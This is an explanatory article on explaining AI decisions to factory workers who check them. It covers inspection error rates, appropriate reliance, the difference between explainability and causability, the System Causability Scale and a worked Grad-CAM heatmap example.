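# Explaining AI Decisions to Industrial Workers Who Check Them: Explainability, Causability and Appropriate Reliance

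## AI outputs in industry and the workers who check them

Manufacturers use artificial intelligence to inspect products, predict machine breakdowns and control continuous processes such as pulp making and mineral processing. Most of these systems use a model that a developer has trained on past images or sensor readings. The model then produces a label, score, forecast or recommendation for each new case. In many plants, a worker checks this output and accepts or overrules it before it takes effect, partly because models make mistakes and partly because someone has to be responsible for the result.

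Checking an AI output is difficult because the worker usually cannot see how the model arrived at it. *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan, 2025) lists this "black box" quality among the main obstacles to using AI in factories. Explainable AI refers to methods that show which parts of the input or the model contributed to an output, for instance by colouring the suspicious region of a photograph. Whether such an explanation improves the check depends on the kind of output, what the worker already knows about it, how the model tends to err, and which outputs reach the worker.

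### Three kinds of output

A defect classification labels a product, or a spot on it, as good or bad. Electronics plants use it heavily. After soldering, an automated optical inspection machine photographs each printed circuit board and flags the joints that look wrong, and a worker then decides whether they are defective. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) uses records of nearly six million solder pins from one such production line, where an operator inspected every flagged pin and labelled it good or bad. The worker can often decide immediately by looking at the joint.

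Vibration sensors on a pump or turbine feed a model, which warns of a possible failure when the readings depart from their normal pattern. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025), describes the vibration analysts and power plant operators who receive these warnings, watch several screens at once and need experience to tell a real irregularity from noise. Because the failure has not happened yet, they check a warning indirectly, against similar past incidents, logbook entries and other alarms that went off at the same time. If a crew replaces a bearing because of a warning, they may never learn whether the old one would have failed.

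AI systems can recommend process settings, such as a temperature or a flow rate, to control-room operators, usually based on a forecast. Workers have the least evidence for checking this kind of output. According to the guidebook, a change in a pulp mill's digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips, takes several hours to show its effect. Simulations also leave out outside disturbances, so an adjustment that looks right in the model can be wrong in the plant. And because operators can choose only one setting at a time, they can't see what another would have done.

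These differences affect how easily experimenters can score workers' decisions. A worker's verdict on a circuit board is easy to score because someone can find out whether the board is defective, but an operator's decision to ignore a recommended temperature is much harder to score.

### What the worker contributes

A pilot at a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory shows what a person adds to AI inspection. In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that moves a camera over finished cooker hoods while a model marks suspected surface defects on the operator's screen. The model's results matched reference inspections about 85% of the time. Most of its errors came from white hoods, where the backlit icons on the control panel resembled surface damage. An operator would not make that mistake, because operators know what a button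 is and why it glows. The model had learned only what damage tends to look like in its training images.

Other knowledge is harder to write down. The inspection operators in the EXPLAIN guidebook judge products by formal criteria, tacit knowledge and what a particular customer has asked for. The customer's requirements can decide the case, because the final draft of the 2026 revision of ISO's international vocabulary standard, *Quality management*, defines a defect as a "nonconformity related to an intended or specified use". The same mark may be a defect for one buyer and acceptable to another, so the photograph alone is not enough to classify it. Process operators think in terms of causes, such as how a valve affects pressure, but common explanation methods report correlations. This mismatch is one reason researchers distinguish explainability from causability, the causal understanding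 that a person actually gains.

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) suggests that operators' experience could be particularly valuable for rare or previously unseen defects, where training data are scarce or absent. This is plausible but not yet a finding, because the paper's inspection system is still being developed.

Workers who check AI outputs also make mistakes. *DVQI* (2023), which presents a commercial inspection system, cites a Sandia National Laboratories study in which human inspectors missed 20% to 30% of defects across several types of inspection task. Inspectors miss more defects during long shifts. A human check is useful to the extent that people and models fail on different items, as they did with the glowing buttons.

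### Verification and validation

Engineers both verify and validate a system before they rely on it. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the standard definitions. *Verification* (2024) is confirmation, through objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". *Validation* (2024) is the same kind of confirmation for "a specific intended use or application". Both definitions come from the 2015 edition of the ISO vocabulary, which ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced.

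NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, distinguishes verification, which checks whether the team built the product right, from validation, which checks whether it built the right product. Engineers run verification tests against approved requirements in a controlled environment. They run validation tests in realistic conditions to find out whether typical users can do their work with the product. The handbook also warns that approval in one application should not count as approval in the next, which applies well to a model borrowed from another production line.

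A system can pass verification and fail validation. Pfab and Rothering (2025) report an example from electronics in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, though they do not describe it in these terms. Optical inspection machines send many good boards, known in the trade as "false calls", to the manual inspection station. The two Siemens researchers trained models to release false calls automatically before they reached the worker. Their specification required the models to let through at most 1% of real defects and remove at least 40% of the good items from the worker's queue.

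The researchers trained and tested the models on the first half of a chronological dataset, drawing the test items at random from that half. Two models met both targets on average over ten runs, though results varied so much between runs that even this pass was shaky. The researchers then fed them the second half in five successive slices, as if the models had gone into production. One let through between 5.3% and 9.4% of the defects, depending on the slice, and the other between 10.2% and 15%. Both models failed from the first slice. Production had drifted over time, and test items from the same period as the training data could not reveal it. Electropedia's definition of validation includes simulated conditions of use, so replaying later production data is a fair example of validation, and it takes little effort.

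The word "validation" has two other meanings that cause confusion. Machine-learning developers use a "validation set", a portion of data they hold back while building a model. Some authors write that a worker "validates" a single output, meaning the worker checks whether it is right.

### Measuring errors

In an invented example to illustrate the error measures, a station sees 10,000 circuit boards a day, 100 of them defective. The AI flags 95 of the defective boards and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. Workers inspect only the flagged boards, and the rest continue down the line.

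| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

A false alarm is a good item that the AI flags, and a miss is a defective item that it does not flag. The station has 198 false alarms and 5 misses. The detection rate is the share of defective items that the AI flags, which is 95/100, or 95%. The false alarm rate is the share of good items that it flags, which is 198/9,900, or 2%.

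Despite these figures, only 95 of the 293 flagged boards (32%) are defective, because good boards are so numerous that 2% of them outnumber 95% of the bad ones. A worker at this station therefore finds that about two in three flags are wrong. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common defects are. If 14% of the boards were defective, about 89% of the flags would be correct at the same two rates. Real stations can have a far higher share of false calls than this invented one. In the data that Pfab and Rothering used, about 99% of the items awaiting a human verdict were false calls.

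Accuracy, the share of all items that the AI classifies correctly, does not show most of this. The station's AI scores 98.0%, but a machine that passed every board without inspecting any would score 99%. Pfab and Rothering encountered the same problem when a dummy model that always gave the most common answer reached 99.2% accuracy, higher than nearly all of the trained models.

Balanced accuracy avoids the trap by giving defective and good items equal weight:

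balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of defective items flagged + share of good items passed)

The station's balanced accuracy is ½ × (95% + 98%) = 96.5%, while the machine that passes everything gets ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, no better than a coin toss. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) used balanced accuracy and the detection rate to score factory workers who checked circuit boards with AI support.

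Giving false alarms and misses equal weight is a convention, but factories seldom consider them equally bad. A false alarm takes a few seconds to inspect, and a worker who accepts it rejects a good board. A miss lets a faulty product through. Developers can usually trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the AI flags a defect, but there are limits in both directions. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes that too many false rejects reduce production and operators' confidence, while filtering them too aggressively may suppress real defects.

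### Accepting and overruling

The errors discussed so far are the AI's. The worker's decision about an AI output can also be right or wrong, and the combinations of output and decision have names.

| | Worker accepts | Worker overrules |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance often comes from following the AI without really doing the task. Underreliance can come from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine even when its judgement is better than one's own. The table classifies results, not the reasons for them, so a worker who guesses will sometimes end up in the right cell.

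At the invented station, a worker who accepts a flag treats the board as defective, and one who overrules it releases the board as good. Overreliance therefore wastes up to 198 good boards a day, and underreliance lets up to 95 defective ones escape. Overreliance would let defects through, as many people expect, if workers also reviewed the boards that the AI had passed.

Counting correct decisions is as misleading for workers as it is for models. A worker who passes every flagged board is right on 68% of them but releases all 95 defects, while one who accepts every flag is right on 32%. A useful test has to score workers' decisions separately for correct and incorrect AI outputs.

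### The boards that nobody checks

The AI doesn't flag five of the day's 100 defective boards, so the workers never see them. Even workers who never misjudged a board would find only the other 95. If workers recognise a share *w* of the defective boards that reach them, the station catches 0.95 × *w* of all defective boards. With inspectors who miss 20%, the lower of the Sandia figures, that is 76%. A human check placed after the AI's flags can remove false alarms but cannot raise the detection rate above the AI's own.

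Ünal and colleagues judged their detector's 85% accuracy acceptable for the pilot because an operator looks at every flagged region. This check can catch false alarms, which made up most of the errors, but not misses, a limitation that is easy to overlook when approving a system. Eye tracking also showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often once the system was in place, so they are now less likely to happen to notice a scratch that the detector misses.

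The workers cannot tell how many defects the model misses. They see 95 defective boards but don't know whether the day's total was 100 or 200. Pfab and Rothering point out that monitoring a model requires true labels, which the model is meant to spare people from producing. They mention random sampling as a simple remedy, but it is slow when misses are rare. If workers at the invented station checked 300 randomly chosen unflagged boards each day, roughly doubling their inspection work, they would find a missed defect about once every six or seven days.

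An explanation can help with flagged boards. A heatmap colours the image regions that mattered most to the output, directing the worker to a particular joint. If the joint is cracked, the worker is less likely to dismiss the flag as another false alarm. If the highlighted spot is a speck of dust or a reflection, the worker has a good reason to release the board. This assumes that the heatmap reflects what determined the score, which needs to be tested separately.

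An explanation cannot bring an unflagged board to a worker's attention. It also doesn't add a second opinion, because, as Senoner and colleagues stress, the heatmap contains no more information from the AI than the score already did. Showing heatmaps for every board would be impractical. Workers in their experiment took about five seconds per image, and at that pace the 293 flagged boards would take less than half an hour to check, while the remaining 9,707 would take more than thirteen hours. The model also detected too little wrong with the five missed boards to flag them, so its heatmaps may well give workers no reason to look in the right place.

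To find those five, the factory has to change which boards workers see. It can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. It can also use an uncertainty estimate, a number for how unsure the model is about one output, and send doubtful boards to a worker, flagged or not. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* uses this approach. It would catch missed defects that the model was unsure about. Defects that the model confidently missed will surface only in a random sample, in a later test or at the customer's.

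## The difference between explainability and causability

A heatmap can direct a worker to the right solder joint by showing which pixels lowered its quality score, but the worker may still be unsure what is wrong with it. Whether the heatmap helps someone understand the joint depends on who is looking, what they know about soldering and what they have to decide. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs et al., 2019) uses "explainability" for showing what contributed to a system's output and "causability" for how well a person understands the result through the explanation.

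### A distinction from medicine

Explainability, in the technical sense, is a property of a system. It concerns only the parts of the input and of the model that contributed to a prediction, not how people think. Causability is a property of a person. It is the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert "a specified level of causal understanding" effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily "in a specified context of use".

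Holzinger and colleagues modelled causability on usability. Usability researchers measure how well particular people can do particular work with a product, and Holzinger and colleagues wanted similar measurements for explanations. An explanation is effective if it describes the output in adequate detail, efficient if it takes the user little time and effort, and satisfactory if it is useful for the decision. The "specified context" matters a great deal in a factory, where a heatmap that helps an inspector with a magnifier and a minute to spare may be useless to one who has five seconds per board.

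The paper's main example is a liver biopsy. The researchers asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis, and he listed about a dozen findings, including fat in roughly 30% of the tissue and swollen liver cells surrounded by white blood cells. He concluded that the picture matched liver inflammation from alcohol and ended the diagnosis by asking, "History of alcohol abuse?" The slide did not show the cause, so he inferred it from what he knew about livers and asked for the information that would confirm it. A heatmap of the same slide might colour the same swollen cells, but it would not connect them with alcohol or prompt the question.

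Human explanations are not a perfect standard either. The same paper points out that experts often cannot explain their own decisions. A veteran inspector, for example, may be unable to say why a part "looks wrong".

### The formal account, applied to a circuit board

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, put the distinction into symbols. A statement *s*, whether it comes from a person or a machine, is a function of three things:

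*s* = *f*(*r*, *k*, *c*)

Here *r* stands for the representations of an unknown fact, *k* for existing knowledge and *c* for context. The Siemens experiment by Senoner and colleagues gives a real example of each. Workers saw a quality score for each circuit board, knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect, and had to approve or reject the board. Some also saw a heatmap.

| | Model | Worker |
|---|---|---|
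| Representation *r* | Pixels of the photograph | The photograph as the worker sees it |
| Knowledge *k* | Whatever training has stored in the model | Written criteria, experience of the line, tacit skill |
| Context *c* | The computer and software that run the model | The workplace, the screen and the time available |
| Statement *s* | A quality score | "Approve" or "reject" |

Both statements are about whether the board is sound, which is unknown. The worker and the machine each have a model of that fact, which Holzinger and colleagues write as *m*ₕ for the human and *m*ₘ for the machine. Ideally, the statements would agree with each other and with the truth. The researchers give two reasons why this often fails. The truth is not always well defined, as with blemishes that only some customers accept. Also, people tend to reason about causes, while most machine-learning models rely on correlations.

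Suppose the model gives a board a score of 62 and the heatmap colours the left edge of one joint. Explainability concerns only the machine's side, *r*ₘ and *m*ₘ. The coloured edge means that those pixels pulled the score down, but only if the heatmap is faithful to the model. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), industrial studies overwhelmingly show heatmaps on "the right region" without testing whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction.

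Causability concerns *m*ₕ. The worker looks at the edge, sees that the solder has not spread over the metal pad, and knows that this happens when the pad is dirty or the joint was too cool. Nearly all of this causal understanding comes from the worker's own knowledge. The heatmap shows which part of the image affected the score, but not why the solder failed. The same coloured edge could result from a dirty pad, too little solder paste, a cool oven or a shadow in the photograph.

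Measuring causability is straightforward when one person explains something to another, because the explanation already uses human concepts. For a machine's explanation, the paper requires either that the machine's model, *m*ₘ, be causal or that someone define a mapping between it and the human model, *m*ₕ. (The 2020 text prints the symbol for the human model in the first requirement, but the 2019 version, and the remark that most machine-learning algorithms don't meet the condition, make clear that the machine's model is meant.) A network that learned from photographs labelled "good" and "bad" contains nothing about ovens or solder paste, so an inspection station needs the mapping.

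In *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, Holzinger (2021) compares mapping between explainability and causability to finding similar areas on two completely different maps. He calls heatmaps "mechanical explanations" and considers them a good preliminary step, but he gives no procedure for completing the mapping. At a soldering station, process engineers could list common heatmap patterns alongside the physical faults they suggest and the usual causes of those faults. For instance, colour along the edge of a pad would point to poor wetting, and the worker could then consider pad cleanliness and oven temperature as causes. Even a good list would not guarantee understanding, which, as Holzinger acknowledges, also depends on the user's prior knowledge and expectations.

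The mapping is much easier when the output is a count of things that people can see. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl et al., 2023) discusses software that measures Ki-67, a marker of cell growth, as the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that have taken up a stain. The software should mark every nucleus as positive or negative and calculate the percentage from those marks. A pathologist can then look at the same nuclei and click on any that the software got wrong. In a factory, the equivalent would be an X-ray system that outlines each void in a solder joint and adds up the areas. A worker could check that total void by void, which is not possible with a quality score of 62.

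### Causality, causal inference and counterfactuals

Causability is easy to confuse with causality and causal inference. Causality is a relation between events, such as a cool oven producing a weak joint. Causal inference is the set of methods for establishing such relations from data and experiments. Causability is how well an explanation conveys causes to somebody. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023), a review of 51 publications, distinguishes causability from causality for this reason. A plant could have a correct causal model of its soldering line and print it as a diagram with two hundred arrows. The causal inference would have succeeded, but the diagram would have very low causability for the inspector.

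The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which both Holzinger and colleagues and Carloni and colleagues adopt. On a soldering line, they would look like this:

- **Association:** Do weak joints tend to come from hours when the oven ran cool?
- **Intervention:** What will happen to the number of weak joints if someone raises the temperature?
- **Counterfactual:** Would this particular joint have held if the oven had been hotter?

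Pearl argues that conventional AI classifiers remain at the level of association. This is risky for anyone who wants to use them to change a process. Suppose operators raise the oven temperature for thick boards, which are hard to heat through and often end up with weak joints anyway. The plant's records will then show more weak joints at high temperatures. A model trained on these records can predict weak joints quite well, and an explanation can correctly show that temperature raised the predicted risk. But an operator who concludes that the oven is too hot and turns it down will weaken the joints on thick boards further.

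The order of events can mislead in the same way. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) simulated a parking-fine process in which officials submit a fine and call a tow truck. An analysis of the order of events placed one task after the other, but a separate causal analysis found that neither depended on the other, so speeding up one would not make the other happen sooner.

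The word "counterfactual" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. As Carloni and colleagues explain, a counterfactual explanation in explainable AI is the smallest change to an input that would change the prediction. An example is "if this dark patch were lighter, the board would score above 90." This is a causal claim about the software, since changing the pixels changes the score, but it is not a claim about the solder. Pearl's counterfactuals, by contrast, concern what would have happened in the world.

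*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) classified 25 methods for producing counterfactual explanations and found that only one, Recourse, drew on a formal theory of causality. Recourse has to assume a partial and imperfect causal model. The reviewers conclude that most of the other methods produce spurious correlations, which can lead to biased or mistaken explanations.

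That warning is fair for someone who wants to adjust an oven, but too harsh for someone checking a model's output, who needs to know if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Plass and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model whose predictions were associated with the marks that surgeons draw on the skin. A doctor who saw a pen mark highlighted in an explanation would learn nothing about what causes melanoma, but would have good reason to disregard the output.

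### Accepting a part, repairing it and adjusting the process

A worker can ask why the model gave an output or why a defect occurred. How much each answer matters depends on the decision.

| Decision | Why did the model give this output? | Why did the defect occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the part | Helps to tell a real flaw from a reflection or speck of dust | Usually unnecessary |
| Repair the part | Helps to locate the fault | Often necessary, at least for the immediate cause |
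| Adjust the process | Of little use without further investigation | Necessary, together with the likely effect of the change |

An inspector who accepts or rejects a board has to know whether it meets the requirement. The requirement concerns the condition of the solder joint and seldom how it got that way, so an inspector can correctly reject a cracked joint without knowing what cracked it. A repair technician also needs to know the cause before deciding what to do, because fresh solder on a dirty pad, for example, will probably fail again.

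A single heatmap is almost useless for deciding how to adjust a process, but a few hundred may be informative. If most of them highlight joints in the same corner of the panel, an engineer might suspect uneven heating there. This is only a guess until someone tests it, for example by running a trial batch with a different oven setting. Carloni and colleagues identified three approaches in the literature. Some researchers use explainable AI in this way, as a source of causal hypotheses to test by experiment. Others criticise it for lacking causality. A third group, whose view the reviewers prefer, wants to build explanations on causal models from the start.

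The other kinds of AI output fit this scheme less well. A maintenance crew can accept a warning about a bearing and schedule an inspection without knowing why the bearing is wearing out. But a recommended process setting, such as a new temperature, is a claim about cause and effect, because it implies that the change will improve the result. Even to decide whether to follow the recommendation, an operator needs some account of what the change will do to the process, which a list of the sensor readings that influenced the recommendation doesn't provide.

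The evidence that causal information improves decisions is mixed. Chou and colleagues describe experiments by Zheng and others in which it helped people who had no prior knowledge or beliefs about the task, but not people who already knew the domain. Although these weren't factory tasks, an experienced inspector at a familiar station resembles the people who didn't benefit. A plant could reasonably start by giving causal explanations to trainees and to workers who have just moved to an unfamiliar product, since they are more like the people who did.

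### The System Causability Scale

To measure causability, Holzinger and colleagues adapted the System Usability Scale, a well-known questionnaire. John Brooke devised it in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation to measure quickly how usable people find a product. Like the original, the causability version has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the 2020 paper's one worked example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from age, sex, smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure.

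| | Statement (shortened) | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4 | I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| 5 | The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6 | I could use the explanations with what I already know | 3 |
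| 7 | I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| 8 | Most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly | 3 |
| 9 | I needed no further references, such as guidelines or regulations | 4 |
| 10 | I received the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, the highest possible sum:

score = (3 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 50 = 43 / 50 = 0.86

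Framingham is a statistical prediction tool, yet the doctor gave it full marks for helping with causality (statement 5). Doctors already know a good deal about how smoking and high blood pressure damage arteries, so a list of risk factors may be enough to remind them. As with the solder joint, much of the understanding may have come from the person rather than the tool.

### What the score can and cannot measure

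The Framingham example is meant only to illustrate how to calculate a score. Because it involves one rater and one tool, it cannot show whether two doctors would agree, whether the same doctor would give similar answers a month later, or whether a better explanation would score higher.

The score ranges from 0.2 to 1. The lowest rating is 1, so a user who strongly disagrees with all ten items still scores 10/50, or 0.2, and a user who is neutral throughout scores 0.6. *APOLLO* (2024), a study of AI-generated warnings about phishing emails, wrongly gives the range as 0 to 1. Subtracting 10 from the sum and dividing by 40 would produce that range, and would change the Framingham score to 0.825.

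The causability scale also has no established average. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with a supposed average of 0.68, but that number comes from the usability questionnaire, for which decades of use have established 68 out of 100 as a typical score. The usability questionnaire uses a different formula, and the 2020 paper mentions its benchmark only as background. On the causability scale, 0.68 means an average rating of 3.4, slightly better than neutral.

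Agreeing with any of the ten statements on the causability scale raises the score. The older usability questionnaire alternates favourable statements with unfavourable ones, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use", so a person who strongly agrees with everything scores in the middle. The same person would get a perfect 1.0 on the causability scale. This is a particular concern in a factory where workers suspect management wants to hear good news about its new system.

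Adding up the ratings also assumes that the steps between answers are equal. Holzinger and colleagues themselves warn that the answers are ordinal, meaning that they have an order, but the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Reporting how many workers chose each answer to each statement avoids this problem and is more informative than a single number.

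A more basic weakness is that only statements 1 and 5 mention causes. The others deal with ease, speed, consistency and similar qualities. A worker who strongly disagreed with both causal statements and strongly agreed with the other eight would give a score of (2 × 1 + 8 × 5) / 50 = 0.84, almost as high as Framingham's, to an explanation that taught them nothing about causes. A fast, tidy heatmap could score nearly as high.

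Finally, users report what they think they understood, which may differ from what they can show. In experiments by Furby and colleagues, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an AI model. Some players saw only the suggested move. Others also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total value of their cards, and some could change these concepts or view heatmaps. All the groups scored 0.70 or more. Players with an accurate model and no explanation scored 0.74, as high as some of the groups who could inspect and change the concepts, so they had apparently agreed with statements about explanations they never received.

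In the same study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used a similar system to diagnose skin conditions. Those with heatmaps scored 0.67 on the scale and those without scored 0.68, although the heatmap group diagnosed 81.7% of the images correctly and the other group 75%. The groups were too small to establish whether heatmaps improved the diagnoses, so there may have been no real benefit for the scale to detect. But a factory that used only the questionnaire would have had no reason to investigate further.

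### Later validation and use in industry

Researchers have done little to validate the scale since 2020. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), which introduces a rival questionnaire, remarks that Holzinger's scale and the usability questionnaire it was based on put brevity ahead of absolute validity. Other researchers later filled some of the gaps in the usability questionnaire's validation, finding, for instance, that it measures both how usable a product is and how easily people learn it, which are separate things. A similar analysis of the causability scale would be valuable because few of its statements concern causes.

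Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, made the most systematic attempt so far. They translated the statements into Italian, had another translator put them back into English, and sent the result to the scale's main developer for correction. Fifteen experts then judged whether each statement was necessary. For each one, the researchers calculated a content validity ratio:

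ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *n* is the number of experts who call the statement necessary and *N* is the number of experts. The ratio is 1 if all of them do and 0 if exactly half do. Statement 8, that most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, got 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.49, and the researchers dropped it. Among the nine survivors, the lowest ratio, 0.55, belonged to the statement about understanding cause and effect. It is odd that experts should have had the most doubts about the statement closest to the scale's purpose.

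The Italian version divides the sum by 45, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. Without statement 8, the score in the Framingham example would rise from 0.86 to 40/45, or 0.89. Experts considered most of the statements relevant, and five students who thought aloud as they answered the final version understood the wording. The researchers did not test whether people's answers stay stable over time, so they recommend caution. It is still an open question whether people with high scores understand more.

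Most published uses of the scale are medical. Attanasio and Mortezapour mention a study in which 11 pathologists rated a tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer. Factory studies that use the scale are hard to find. The closest work is by Fahland and colleagues, who studied business processes and wrote their own questions, three of them for causability. To test the wording, they asked independent judges to sort draft questions by the quality each was supposed to measure. In the first round, the judges sorted only 44% of the causability questions correctly. The figure rose to 81% after the researchers reworded the questions twice and kept the best three. The judges struggled to recognise questions about causability even with the definitions in front of them, so factory workers will probably interpret such questions in different ways too.

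The scale is still an easy way to collect complaints. Low ratings for statements 3, 4 or 10 point to problems that a designer can fix, such as a heatmap that workers cannot enlarge or that appears too late. A plant should rewrite statement 9 to mention customer specifications instead of medical guidelines. It should also test understanding directly by showing workers a heatmap, asking them to name the physical fault, and comparing their answers with a laboratory examination of the joint. The plant needs separate behavioural measures to find out whether workers then accept correct outputs and overrule wrong ones.

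### Objections to the concept

Some scepticism about the term "causability" is reasonable, because few researchers use it. A literature review by Chou and colleagues found only one recent article that proposed an explanation framework based on causability, and that framework was not based on a theory of causality. Other researchers have since adopted the term, but its originators remain prominent among those who use it. Holzinger and Müller, for instance, also co-wrote the pathology review by Plass and colleagues. An engineer can leave "causability" out of a specification without losing anything, as long as it states what a worker should understand after seeing the explanation.

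Disagreement about the definition is more serious. Fahland and colleagues collected one definition of causability as the extent to which an explanation makes the causal relationships between inputs and predictions explicit. Their own definition requires an explanation to give the reasons for the condition it explains, such as a late pizza delivery. A faithful heatmap of a solder joint could do well by the first definition but would fail the second. Even the originators of causability describe it variously as a property of a person, a measure of an interface and a measure of the quality of an explanation.

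Usability is ambiguous in a similar way, since it also depends on a product, a user and a task, yet people have measured it productively for decades. Such a concept becomes workable once people state what "specified" means in the definition. For example, a plant might require that inspectors with six months' experience can use the heatmap to name the type of fault within ten seconds in nine out of ten cases. Two engineers who disagree about what causability means could still agree on whether the station passes that test.

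The most important objection in practice is that a correlational model may be unable to support causal understanding at all. Chou and colleagues argue that explanations need a foundation in causal theory. They add that explanations should be counterfactual, suit the particular user, allow that user to ask questions, and use the concepts of the domain. Very few industrial systems could meet all of these conditions.

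Holzinger accepts that current models are correlational but wants to keep them. He rejects the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's advice to replace black-box models with interpretable ones in high-stakes decisions, because he thinks this would sacrifice the best-performing methods. He would rather add an interface that lets experts ask what-if questions, such as what would happen to a diagnosis "if the cells are slightly bigger".

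Neither part of this reply is entirely convincing for a factory. The claim about performance is empirical, so a plant can check it by training an interpretable model on its own data and comparing the results. What-if questions show only how the model responds, and the real process may respond differently. If the operator with the thick boards asked what would happen at a lower oven temperature, the model would wrongly predict fewer weak joints.

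A better reply is that the person checking the decision can supply the causal knowledge instead of the model. The pathologist who asked about alcohol already had it, as does an inspector who recognises a dirty pad. For such people, it can be enough for the software to direct them to the right evidence. This works best for visible defects and experienced workers. It works much less well for a recommended setting in a pulp digester, where even a veteran operator may not know what the change will do. Somebody then has to get the causal knowledge from a model of the process or controlled trials before any explanation can include it.

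## Choosing an explanation and testing that it reflects the model

Choosing an explanation starts with the worker's question. The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning it reflects what drove the model's output. Engineers can test this on stored images or sensor readings before any worker sees the explanation.

### Six questions and the explanations that answer them

*Where is the problem?* A heatmap answers this, which makes it a natural choice for large products with small defects.

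A sensor model may use dozens of readings, and a worker checking a warning may need to know which of them raised it. A feature attribution gives each reading a share of the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented the best-known method, SHAP, which assigns each feature an importance value for one prediction.

*What does this resemble?* A neural network converts each image or recording into a list of numbers before it produces an output. Software can search the archive for past cases with the most similar numbers and show how they turned out. A maintenance crew could then see that three earlier pumps with similar vibration patterns had worn bearings. If a defect is too rare to be in the archive, the item can be compared with a good part instead. *InspectorGPT* (2026) describes an inspection model that compares each item with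 a normal reference image and writes out the differences.

*What would change the output?* From a counterfactual explanation, the operator might learn that the warning would clear if vibration fell from 7 to 5 millimetres per second. This is most useful for borderline cases. An engineer can easily test it by entering the lower reading and checking whether the warning clears. The test does not show that the change is possible in the plant, where lower vibration might also require a lower speed.

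An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of if–then rules, can show workers the rule behind a decision without a separate explanation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* mentions an example from chip making, where Park and Kim replaced a neural network with a system of fuzzy rules, which have gradual instead of sharp limits. A rule shown on the screen is faithful by construction if it is the same rule that computed the output. But a rule such as "reject if the texture score exceeds 0.7" explains little if a neural network calculated the texture score.

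*Why?* Language models can answer this in ordinary sentences, which are the easiest explanations to read and among the hardest to test.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make a heatmap. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these maps in four steps:

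1. Choose a class, such as "defective", and take the network's raw score for it, *y*.
2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast *y* would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each map to get the map's weight, *α*.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, replace negative values with zero, and stretch the grid to the size of the photograph.

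In symbols, where *A*ₖ is feature map number *k* and *Z* is the number of cells in it:

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), summed over all cells (*i*, *j*)

heatmap(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)), summed over all maps *k*

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each. The gradients in map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients in map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.2. The pattern in map 1 raises the defect score and the pattern in map 2 lowers it.

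| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

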